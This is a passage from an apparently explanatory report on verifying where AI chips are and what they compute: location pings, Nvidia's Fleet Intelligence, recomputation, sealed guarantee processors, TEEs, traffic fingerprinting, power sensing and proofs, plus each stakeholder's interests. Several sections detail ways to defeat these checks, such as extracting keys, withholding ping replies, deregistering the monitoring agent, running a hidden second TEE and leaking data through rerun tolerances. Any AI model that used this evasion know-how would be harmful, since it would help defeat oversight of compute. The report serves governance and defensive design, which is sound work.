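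At 20 miles, pings also can't reliably distinguish two nearby data centres. If a licensed buyer in Johor sold the chips to an unlicensed neighbour, the timings would hardly change.

### How the method can fail

The scheme's security depends on the private key. If someone extracted it from the chip, a small device in Singapore could sign replies while the chip worked in Shenzhen. According to Petrie, Nvidia's public documents place the key on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove, so an attacker would need highly specialised tools. That should stop an ordinary smuggler, but perhaps not a government. Voltgrid News also reports a warning that an opponent with enough money and skill could fake an approved location.

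An owner can also delay the replies. This can make the limit on the chip's distance too large to be useful, but it can't make a distant chip look close. A reply that takes 150 milliseconds could come from anywhere within 15,000 km, which is most of the Earth. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could treat such results as a sign of tampering, though a poor connection might produce some of them.

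The simplest way to evade a ping is not to reply. A smuggler could keep the chip off the internet or block the landmarks' traffic. But chips also stop replying when they break, sit in a warehouse or run in a secure facility with no outside connection, so a missing reply is only a reason to look more closely.

Finally, the verifier must know where each chip is supposed to be. If a Malaysian company legally resells its chips to a company in Japan and nobody updates the record, accurate replies from Tokyo will look like evidence of smuggling. IAPS proposed a central register of chips for this reason. CSET wants a single body to track each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes hands several times, and a certified third party to run the servers.

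CSET concludes that location verification would help by giving BIS leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that its shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention. Feldgoise thinks the extra cost would deter some smugglers but that nobody can know how many.

### What it would cost

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare pings with physical inspections. For each one, they modelled the cost of both methods and how many diverted chips each would be expected to detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

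The main reason to check a chip's location with pings from a network of landmarks, rather than by inspection, is probably that an inspector has to travel to every site. To use invented numbers, if the landmarks cost $5 million a year and a site visit costs $20,000, then visiting 1,000 data centres once costs $20 million and visiting 5,000 costs $100 million, while the cost of the landmarks barely changes. Pings are also easy to repeat, whereas an inspector can't tell whether the chips are still there a few days after a visit.

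The ten million scenarios all come from one model. They show that the result doesn't depend on a particular price or smuggling rate within the ranges tested, but they don't show whether the model is right about how smugglers would respond. If most smugglers learned to beat pings, each dollar spent on pings would find fewer chips, and inspections would look better by comparison.

A ping can suggest that a chip is missing, but somebody has to visit the data centre to check. CSET therefore recommends pings as the main method, with inspections to follow up leads. It would let companies start with any method that meets all four criteria, and BIS could decide later whether to require a particular one.

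CSET describes the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS is more optimistic, estimating that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Spread over 500 landmark servers and three years, $1 million is about $56 per server per month. That might rent a small server, but it would leave nothing for staff to investigate chips that don't respond or keep the register up to date. The IAPS figure seems plausible for the pings alone but far too low for an enforcement programme.

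### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool that estimates where its chips are. In December 2025 the company announced optional software that would let data-centre operators monitor the health of their GPUs, and stressed that the GPUs themselves contained no tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. It released the service, called Fleet Intelligence, to all its data-centre customers in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

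An operator installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each server and enrols it with an access token. The agent then streams telemetry to Nvidia's cloud service, including power use, temperature, memory errors and how busy each GPU is. It can read the machine's state but can't change it. Operators get a dashboard of all their GPUs and alerts when something goes wrong, which gives honest operators a reason to install the agent.

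Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation, in which a device produces a signed report on its own state. According to Nvidia, the agent collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, signed with a certificate stored on the device. Another Nvidia service compares these measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand. A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but not where it is.

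To locate a GPU, Nvidia's service combines its readings with the delay in communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, relaying a Reuters report, compares the service's accuracy to that of IP geolocation, which guesses a place from an internet address. IP geolocation usually identifies the country correctly but is much less reliable for the city.

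Telemetry works on three generations of Nvidia data-centre chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin), but attestation works only on the last two. That excludes Hopper's H100, which featured heavily in the 2024 smuggling listings. For an H100, Nvidia has to rely on a program running on a server that the owner controls, with no signed evidence from the GPU.

NVIDIA's *Usage*, the agent's manual, lists a command that deletes a server's credentials and stops it from reporting. Operators need the command when they retire a machine or switch to another monitoring service, but a smuggler could run it too. The GPU would keep working, because the agent can't change the machine. According to the manual, operators can also label each server with a site, but the label is optional and they type it in themselves, so it isn't evidence of where the server is.

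Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs by 30 November 2026, when Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia hasn't said what share of its chips that is. The estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 is more than four times the number covered, and smugglers have no reason to enrol them.

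## How could a training run be checked without revealing it?

A location check can show that a chip is within 300 km of Singapore, but not what it is computing there. To enforce a limit on AI training, a verifier, such as a regulator or a rival government, needs evidence about the computation itself. The prover, usually an AI developer, has to show that it complied with the limit without revealing its training data, its code or the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns during training.

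Governments currently rely mostly on what developers report about their own training runs. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports of large training runs. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

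### Two claims to prove

A developer might have to prove that one model took less than a certain amount of computing, or that a whole data centre did no undeclared training. The second claim is harder to prove because it covers everything the chips did. Gloria Z, who wrote *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* as a fellow at MIRI, gives the example of 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the owner hid 1% of that capacity, the hidden part would perform 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and in a little under four months it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the strict threshold in a treaty MIRI has proposed.

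One way is for each AI company to log every GPU-hour by type of work and publish how much goes into making models more capable, as Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They concede that the basic version couldn't reliably verify a slowdown, but think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. A company with 100,000 GPUs of the same speed could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, so a 6% error could still hide nearly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 19 times the EU threshold.

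How much the verifier must check depends on the rule. If an agreement banned training, the verifier would only need to confirm that the chips were doing inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. If it capped training, the verifier would have to measure each run. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers the cap harder to verify but warns against putting most of the effort into verifying inference alone, because being able to verify training would let some of it continue.

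### Commit first, rerun a sample later

Several later proposals build on a scheme that Yonadav Shavit set out in 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*. Shavit adapted it from proof-of-learning, an academic method for showing that somebody really did train a particular model. In outline, it works like this:

1. During training, firmware on the chip periodically copies the model's weights and computes a hash of each copy.
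2. The chip stores the hashes securely or sends them to a server that the verifier trusts. The developer keeps the copies, called snapshots.
3. Months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The developer supplies the snapshot behind each chosen hash, the snapshot that followed it, and the code and data used in between.
5. A separate computer hashes the snapshots to confirm that they are the originals, reruns that stretch of training and compares the result with the later snapshot.

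The developer has to commit to a history of the training run before learning which part of it the verifier will test. A false history would therefore have to rerun correctly at any point.

The hashes reveal almost nothing, but in step 4 the developer hands over what it wanted to keep secret. Shavit proposed rerunning the work on a neutral cluster of computers that both sides trust. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests less demanding arrangements for cases where some disclosure is acceptable. The developer could keep the logs, like an aircraft's flight recorder, to be opened only if an incident gave reason to. Or regulators could receive them after a delay, when the secrets had lost some of their value.

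The verifier doesn't need to rerun much. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier tests *k* of them at random, then:

- chance of catching at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 tests would have a 96% chance of catching a prover who had falsified 0.1% of the records. The owner in Gloria Z's example hid 1% of the data centre's capacity. If the hidden work falsified 1% of the records, about 300 tests would have a 95% chance of catching it. The number of tests needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. But sampling works only on records that exist, so if a chip's firmware logged nothing, the verifier would have no records from it to test.

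Reruns also don't always match the original run. Chips round every result, so a long sum can come out slightly different if they add the numbers in a different order. The verifier must therefore accept small differences, which a dishonest prover could exploit. This problem is shrinking for inference. According to Cankaya and colleagues, many inference programs already give identical results on the same hardware with the same settings, and in 2026 DeepSeek released software that does so for a large production model. A training run spreads each step over many more chips, so exact repetition is probably harder.

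Nobody has shown the scheme working on a frontier training run. Ansari judges that proof of training needs more research, and notes that Shavit left the design of secure and efficient protocols to future work.

### A sealed processor beside the chip

FlexHEG would not need the neutral cluster, because its tamper-resistant "guarantee processor" would run the check inside the same sealed enclosure as the AI chip.

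In the design that Petrie and Aarne favour, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip must pass through the guarantee processor. The processor can then detect which chips are working together, and nobody has to trust the AI chip's reports about its work. It could also repeat a small random part of the chip's calculations and compare the answers. For Nvidia's Blackwell chip, Petrie and Aarne suggest a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of the chip's computing power, enough to match one of its 192 processing units. The most promising place for it is the network card, which already sits between the chip and the rest of the cluster, and for which a company other than Nvidia could supply a replacement.

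A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that somebody has opened it, which is enough to verify what a chip did in the past. But an agreement about the future also has to stop an owner who openly breaks the seal and carries on training, so it needs a tamper-responsive enclosure. For example, sensors could monitor a mesh of fine conductors in the enclosure's wall and react if anything broke it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the device would then wipe the private key it uses to sign reports. It could also blow many microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently.

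Sealing an AI chip is harder than sealing a bank's security module because a Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. The enclosure has to let air or liquid through but keep tools out. Petrie and Aarne think that a government could probably defeat the best enclosures available now, but that nobody can say what this would cost per chip. This matters because a large secret training run would need thousands of opened chips, and a method that takes a specialist team a week per chip would be little use.

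### Counting operations across many chips

Nvidia's H100 already has FLOP counters. Ansari considers them weak evidence because Nvidia built them for debugging and they are accessible through firmware. Each counter also measures only how much work one chip did, not what the work was for, so the counts from ten thousand chips that were busy for a month don't show whether they trained one large model or a hundred small ones.

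Petrie and Aarne's method follows the work from chip to chip. Each guarantee processor keeps a log with one line for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it now holds. It follows three rules:

- Add the chip's own work to its own line.
- Attach the whole log to any data the chip sends.
- When data arrives, copy any new lines from its log. If the two logs give different figures for the same chip, keep the higher one.

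Suppose an agreement limits a training run to 1,500 units of computing, and a developer uses chips A, B and C. The table compares the log with a simpler method, in which each chip keeps one running total and adds to it the total attached to any data it receives.

| Step | Log on the working chip | Total from the log | Simple running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does 400 units | A 400 | 400 | 400 |
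| B receives A's result and does 300 | A 400, B 300 | 700 | 700 |
| A receives B's result and does 100 more | A 500, B 300 | 800 | 1,200 |
| C receives results from A and B and does 200 | A 500, B 300, C 200 | 1,000 | 2,100 |

The chips did 1,000 units of work (400 + 300 + 100 + 200), which is the figure in the log. The simple total reaches 2,100 because it counts A's first 400 units again each time they reappear in a result that isn't A's. By that total, an honest developer would have appeared to break the limit.

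The developer doesn't have to publish the 1,000-unit figure either. The guarantee processors can combine their logs and sign a statement that the model took less than 1,500 units. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the same approach could support the broader claim that no model above a certain size has ever been trained on a particular set of devices.

Each line of the log takes about 28 bytes, so a cluster of a million chips needs about 30 megabytes per log, far less than the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange. Recording every operation would produce much more data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 chips would together generate a gigabyte of such records every second.

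The compute count would be too low if a developer could pass off the results of earlier training as new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect outside data and vouch for its hash, or that the system could refuse any data whose hash was less than, say, three months old. With that delay and a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ would need ten runs with three months between each, which would take more than two years. The delay would also inconvenience honest developers, who often want to train on recent data.

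The only FlexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power use. It doesn't count FLOP in this way.

### Attestation from inside the chip

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read. Many processors already have one, mainly so that cloud customers can hide their data from the cloud company. A TEE can also attest to the software it runs, much as Nvidia's newer GPUs attest to their firmware. At startup, the hardware hashes each piece of software it loads and signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A verifier can compare these hashes with those of a program it has reviewed.

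To cover a training run, the record must also include the data and code that the developer loads later. Petrie and Aarne name two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are working on such signed records. An auditor with the full logs could use the signatures to confirm that the declared training took place. To keep the logs private, the checking program could run inside a TEE and sign only a certificate that the run had passed.

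For years the main technical objection to using GPU trusted execution environments (TEEs) was scale, because frontier training runs use thousands of GPUs. Much of the published writing on this is out of date. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne wrote that Nvidia's early version worked only within a single server. In a 2026 taxonomy, Ansari still writes that GPU TEEs don't support multi-GPU work, but the claim comes from earlier FlexHEG reports, which also note that Nvidia had suggested the next generation would support it.

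Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a smaller company, Tinfoil, now run private AI services on protected virtual machines, according to Gloria Z. In Tinfoil's design, the start-up program collects attestations from the attached GPUs and adds the results to the machine's own report. This is evidence that inference can be attested across several devices, which large models need because they don't fit in one TEE. Attesting a training run across an entire data centre is a much larger job, and nobody has publicly demonstrated it.

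Gloria Z identifies another weakness, which more chips wouldn't fix. An attestation covers one protected environment, but the same machine can run a second one beside it. Every report from the declared environment could be accurate while the second used spare capacity for something else. An owner might hide 1% of a data centre's capacity this way. Gloria Z suggests also accounting for the whole chip. For instance, the verifier could demand a quick calculation that uses the declared model's weights. A GPU whose memory was full of something else couldn't answer in time.

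The designers of TEEs mostly had in mind a dishonest administrator who controls the software, but a government checking a rival has to assume that the rival owns the building and can take the chips apart. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from TEEs, and manufacturers have patched many of the flaws. TEEs are therefore better suited to domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break its own chips.

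### Fingerprinting the traffic

A verifier who distrusts what happens inside the chips can instead watch the cables. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that sits between an AI data centre and the outside world:

1. All traffic in either direction passes through the device.
2. The device hashes the contents in batches and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. The prover stores the full traffic.
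4. Later the verifier picks some hashes, and the prover sends the matching inputs and outputs to a secure facility.
5. The facility reruns the work and checks that it produces the same hashes.

If enough samples rerun correctly, the declared work accounts for the data centre's time, leaving little capacity for anything else. The device also makes it harder to get the results of a hidden run out of the building. Spare fields in network messages and small gaps in their timing could carry a secret signal, so the device overwrites the fields with random values and sends messages on a fixed schedule.

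Neither side has to trust the other's equipment. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the prover a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the prover can confirm that only hashes leave. Both sides contribute to the random values, so neither can choose them.

Hashing can also expose the prover's data, because a hash hides data only if nobody can guess it. Chatbots often send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a typical model has about 200,000 possible tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable message, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many messages together.

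The estimate for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs is 200 million tokens a second. At about 200 bytes each, mostly packaging, that is 40 gigabytes a second, or 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives to store a year's data would cost about €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of the data centre. A practical system would need far less storage, because it could compress the data and leave out the packaging.

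Data could leak mainly through the small differences allowed between a computation and its rerun. In the worst case, someone could use these differences to smuggle data out of a 200,000-GPU cluster at about 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. Fully repeatable inference would prevent most of this leakage.

All these figures assume that the data centre is serving customers and that somebody is guarding the building against hidden connections. A training run mostly sends data between chips inside the building, which this device doesn't monitor, and Cankaya and colleagues plan a separate design for those internal links. The device is still only a design. A software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second. Companies already sell the main parts, though, and the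 team expects a demonstration to take a few engineers a few months.

### Reading the power cable

GPUs draw power in patterns that depend on the work they are doing. In April 2026, Ansari noted that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson (2026) published some that November in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity with a small, 168-million-parameter language model. The declared work was inference and idling, and the forbidden work was training, some of it disguised in five ways, such as alternating it with inference. Earlier detectors had learned from labelled examples of training, but Kimpson's main detector learned only what five-second windows of the declared work looked like and flagged any window that differed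 too much.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained disguised training, whichever disguise was used. Kimpson also ran it continuously on a day's recordings in which 188 bursts of training, from 5 seconds to 4 minutes long, were hidden among inference. It caught all 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. There were no false alarms during that half hour of inference, but in so short a test the true rate could be as high as six an hour. Even at one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a data centre with a sensor on each of 10,000 GPUs would have more than 1,100 an hour. Like an exposure alert, each one comes from applying a threshold to a noisy signal, and somebody would have to decide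 which to investigate.

The detector also depends on honest recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the alarm stayed on almost the whole time the GPU was idle, so a verifier would soon notice the mistake. When the recordings included some training, the detector treated training as normal and missed hidden training without raising extra alarms. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must supervise the recordings and regularly test the detector with training they arrange themselves.

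Detectors that learn from labelled examples have also done well, but less consistently. Kimpson reports that a 2026 study by Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy on types of model the detector hadn't seen, and that another by Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of GPU. Detection fell to 43% in one study and to between 48% and 88% in the other against some disguises that weren't in the labelled examples, although a second test by Gargiulo and Kulp raised it back to at least 98%. Kimpson didn't try the disguise that caused these drops, or any that adapted to the detector, and didn't test several GPUs working together.

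An alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared. It doesn't show whether the work was training or how many FLOPs it used, so this method suits a ban on training better than a cap. The sensor reveals no weights or data, which makes it one of the more private options. It could also support recomputation, since a separate study by Kimpson and two co-authors found that power readings limit hidden computing much more tightly when the verifier can also rerun the declared work.

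### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could commit to its code and data with a hash, train the model, and then prove that the committed code and data produced it within the FLOP limit. The verifier could check the proof on an ordinary computer, without a neutral cluster, a sealed enclosure or a chipmaker's keys.

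The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. Shavit rejected zero-knowledge proofs for training in 2023 because they were too inefficient at that scale. In June 2026 Gloria Z wrote that they slowed even inference by several orders of magnitude. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 28 hours on 100,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the proof took a thousand times as much computation as the run, it would keep the same GPUs busy for more than three years. Proving only a random sample of the run would take less computation, but the developer would again need to commit to snapshots in advance.

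Proofs of inference are getting closer to practical use. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response. The proofs are zkSNARKs, a type of zero-knowledge proof. Anthropic suggests that they could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. A verifier could use them to confirm that declared inference was genuine, but they don't cover training. A proof about one computation also can't show what the other chips in the building were doing.

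### How close each method is

| Method | Most advanced working example | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and recomputation | Trials with a small model inside a CPU's TEE (Gloria Z) | Needs research |
| FlexHEG | A prototype that measures power (Petrie and Aarne) | Needs research |
| TEEs | Commercial private AI services (Gloria Z) | Needs research for use in governance |
| Traffic fingerprinting | A software simulation (Cankaya and colleagues) | Not rated |
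| Power monitoring | Tests on single GPUs (Kimpson) | Usable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs of inference (Anthropic) | Not rated separately |

FlexHEG would take the longest to deploy. Petrie and Aarne think that an outside team with $10–100 million could build a version that fits existing chips. If it proved easy to add, data centres could have it within two to four years. If chipmakers had to build it in, they would need one to four years to redesign their chips, and it would then take roughly three to four more years for the older chips to become too weak for frontier training. The aim in 2025 was to have the devices ready by 2027, in time for the largest wave of data-centre construction.

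According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, none of the methods is ready for a treaty today. An agreement to pause training now would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed shut until better verification tools allowed them to reopen.

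## What does each party want from hardware verification?

Even with better engineering, none of these methods would get into data centres unless chipmakers built them in, cloud companies ran them, AI developers allowed them to be used with their models, and governments accepted the results. These parties want different things, and most of them can delay or block the rest.

### Chipmakers

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represents 99% of the American chip industry by revenue, its vice president told a Senate committee (Isaacs 2025). In March 2026 it opposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, refused to support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He also argued that rushing unproven features into law would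 damage trust in American chips abroad and hurt exports.

The worry about exports will probably outlast the one about feasibility. Engineers can test whether a location check works, but tests won't make foreign buyers comfortable with a chip that sends data to the US government. According to Transformer, Nvidia sees complaints about back doors and tracking as the same problem, a loss of trust that could reduce its market share. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to check where chips are, but argues that a government mandate would look like American control over customers' equipment. The distinction between voluntary and mandatory checks suits chipmakers, who would keep control of a voluntary system, but it may matter less to customers who know that the US government can ask the chipmaker for the data.

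In July 2025 the SIA and other trade groups asked Congress for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before it passed any mandate. Some testing is clearly sensible, since a demonstration on a few H100s is weak evidence that a system would work on millions of chips. But nobody can test a system at scale until chipmakers deploy it at scale, so a strict version of this demand would postpone the mandate indefinitely.

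Nvidia's position has changed considerably. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. In October 2026 the company called the diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, smuggled chips make up about a third of that computing power. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

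Between the last two statements, in November, news outlets reported that Jensen Huang had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips to China. US officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed disputes the reports about its business, and Jensen Huang testified that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. He resigned on 12 November, and the board reversed his resignation 11 days later. A week after that, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence.

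Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It also wants Congress to write the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to chips into law. A company that has to follow a rule anyway gains if its competitors must follow it too. The written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) adds that "no company alone can stop smuggling", which is true and also moves some of the responsibility onto the government.

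Nvidia has more power to block a verification scheme than any other company, because nobody else can update the firmware on its GPUs or use the keys inside them. The main way around Nvidia would be a guarantee processor on the network card, which another company could supply.

### What Nvidia reportedly told a congressman

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips as a particle physicist, cosponsors the Chip Security Act. In an MIT Technology Review interview published on 12 November 2026, he said Nvidia had privately accepted that it could do what the bill requires. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster described the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this" but said it never put anything in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to MIT Technology Review's request for confirmation. Newsroom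 America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the remarks came from Nvidia representatives working with Foster on the technical questions.

This is one legislator's recollection, and Foster wants the bill to pass, but it is still believable. In May 2025 independent experts told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country a chip was in.

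Foster's account contradicts the SIA less than it seems. The bill as drafted would accept site inspections or company attestations as well as pings, so Nvidia's representatives may have been agreeing to something much easier than a worldwide ping network. The SIA was also speaking for many companies, some of which may lack the keys and firmware Nvidia already has. Foster didn't ask why Nvidia wasn't already doing this voluntarily, and the answer might have shown whether the obstacle was engineering or sales.

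### Cloud companies

Cloud companies want to get chips quickly and rent them to as many customers as they can. In November 2026 BIS made this harder for some of them. Its new rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting chips there to get round the export controls.

Richard Rudometkin is head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller that works with Nvidia and has a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". But the company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that would help customers get approval. Those customers may feel differently, since they would have to run an American company's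 software agent on their servers.

Cloud companies also promise their customers confidentiality. Pings hardly threaten that promise, but rules on remote access threaten it more, because enforcing those rules requires someone to know who the customers are. Industry groups object that data centres without an internet connection couldn't answer pings.

A small neocloud can't do much about this if it needs Nvidia's chips. The largest American cloud companies are in a stronger position because they buy in huge quantities, Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, and Nvidia's new requirement doesn't cover them.

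### AI developers

A developer loses little if a regulator learns where its chips are, but checks on the work those chips do are much more sensitive. Developers can also effectively block some of these checks, since nobody can rerun a stretch of training without their model snapshots, code and data.

Some people at these companies nevertheless want tools of this kind. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors. Their employers may not agree.

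Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading labs and let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

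The waiting period would be hard to check with the methods in the last section. A lab would break it by asking a finished model for research help, which is inference, so a FLOP cap or a training detector would miss it. Proofs of inference such as FlashProve wouldn't show whether a response was research on a successor. An evaluator with a desk in the lab would have a better chance of noticing.

An American evaluator could work inside an American lab under a confidentiality agreement. It is hard to imagine the same evaluator in a Chinese lab, or a Chinese evaluator at Anthropic, so hardware verification would matter most for an international agreement. It would also matter to any developer that feared slowing down alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September, but that doesn't commit them to letting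 anyone monitor their chips. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors.

### American officials and legislators

Congress wants to keep advanced chips out of China while American companies sell theirs to nearly everyone else. A draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) opens by stating that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide. Legislators therefore have some reason to share the SIA's worry about foreign buyers.

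At the December hearing, senators from both parties were angry about smuggling. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said of chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit. Scott also complained that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

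The Trump administration has been less consistent. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to explore location verification, but later that year Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told Transformer that White House policy had shifted towards protecting American chip companies' market share. The administration then relaxed controls on some Nvidia chips. BIS has few staff to enforce the export rules, so it has reason to want checks it can run remotely.

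Legislators now blame the Commerce Department as well as Nvidia. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to know why the administration didn't tell Nvidia about its concerns over Megaspeed. Scott has ordered the department to preserve its "is informed" letters, which BIS sends to tell a company that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed and stopped selling to the company on its own initiative in June 2025. If that is right, officials were already suspicious but didn't formally act, and better data from chips would not have solved that problem.

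Legislators disagree about how much control they want. The early version of the idea that Foster described to Reuters in 2025 included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up. The draft bill was narrower. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it excluded consumer hardware, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and left more invasive measures for later study. Foster now plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a valid licence before it could connect. Location checks alone have wider support, including from the conservative Heritage Foundation, whose *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) recommended checks based on signal delay.

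Washington's main source of power is the export licence. BIS can refuse a sale or attach conditions to it, whether or not the customer likes them. But it still has to persuade customers that an American chip with conditions is better than a foreign one without them.

### Beijing and Chinese buyers

Chinese AI companies want the best chips they can get, whether they buy them legally, smuggle them or rent them abroad. In 2025 Miller said Nvidia's Blackwell chips were far better than anything China could produce. A location check threatens the smuggled supply, and the people who depend on it have no say in the matter.

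The Chinese government has questioned the security of Nvidia's chips and wants its own industry to replace them. In 2025 China was reportedly aiming to triple its production of AI chips within a year. An American tracking mandate would give the government a good argument for telling companies to buy from Huawei instead, and some other governments might find it persuasive too.

China would have much more power over a treaty than over export controls, because a treaty would need its consent. Export controls don't limit what American data centres do, but Chinese negotiators would presumably insist that any agreement to limit training also cover American chips, and that the evidence of compliance not come solely from an American company or agency.

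### Tracking companies and civil liberties

In June 2026 a group of companies that track shipments of sensitive technology endorsed the Chip Security Act, as Perlo (2026) reports in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They are experts on diversion but have no power to block anything, and a mandate would create demand for their services.

The revenue from running landmarks, at least, would be modest. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is far more than IAPS's figure for a software-only scheme, but still a tiny expense for Nvidia. Using existing cloud servers could lower the cost, as a demonstration on H100s did with Google's.

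Civil-liberties groups have less reason to object to pings than to contact tracing, because a contact log shows whom a person met, while a ping shows roughly where a company keeps its equipment. Foster's licensing plan would raise a larger issue, because a computer would need official permission to work. A rule that covered only data-centre GPUs would affect few people directly, but it would set a precedent that a later government could extend.

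### Why one design can't satisfy everyone

The sharpest conflict is between an export regulator, a treaty partner and an ordinary customer:

| Party | What it needs | What it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Export regulator | The identity and location of each chip | A reply that could have come from any chip |
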